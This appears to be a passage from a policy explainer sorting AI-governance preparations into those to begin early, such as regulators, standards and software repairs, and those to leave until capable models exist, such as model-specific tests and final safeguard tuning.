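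Start early:

- **Laws that create a regulator and emergency powers.** Legislators can hurry a vote, but a regulator still has to hire and train staff. Once the powers exist, the government can use them within days.
- **Technical standards and independent evaluators.** The EU had a law and a deadline but not enough standards, and had to move the deadline.
- **Repairs to critical software.** Anthropic thinks that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI improves substantially within months. AI can find flaws quickly, but the owners of hospitals and power grids still have to install the fixes.
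- **Serial research and the training of senior researchers.** Extra money at the end does little to speed up either.
- **Safety research and contacts in China.** Forethought expects these to take a long time to develop, and a limit on AI that covers only one country is much weaker.

Leave until capable systems exist:

- **The exact tests and danger thresholds for each model.** The AI Security Institute has had to keep building harder hacking tests since 2023, so detailed tests written years ahead would soon be too easy.
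- **The final tuning of safeguards.** Developers need the model itself to see which attacks get through and which harmless requests they are blocking. The basic filters have to exist already.
- **Large searches for software flaws.** Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks, so people who do this work by hand now will soon be able to do far more of it for the same money.
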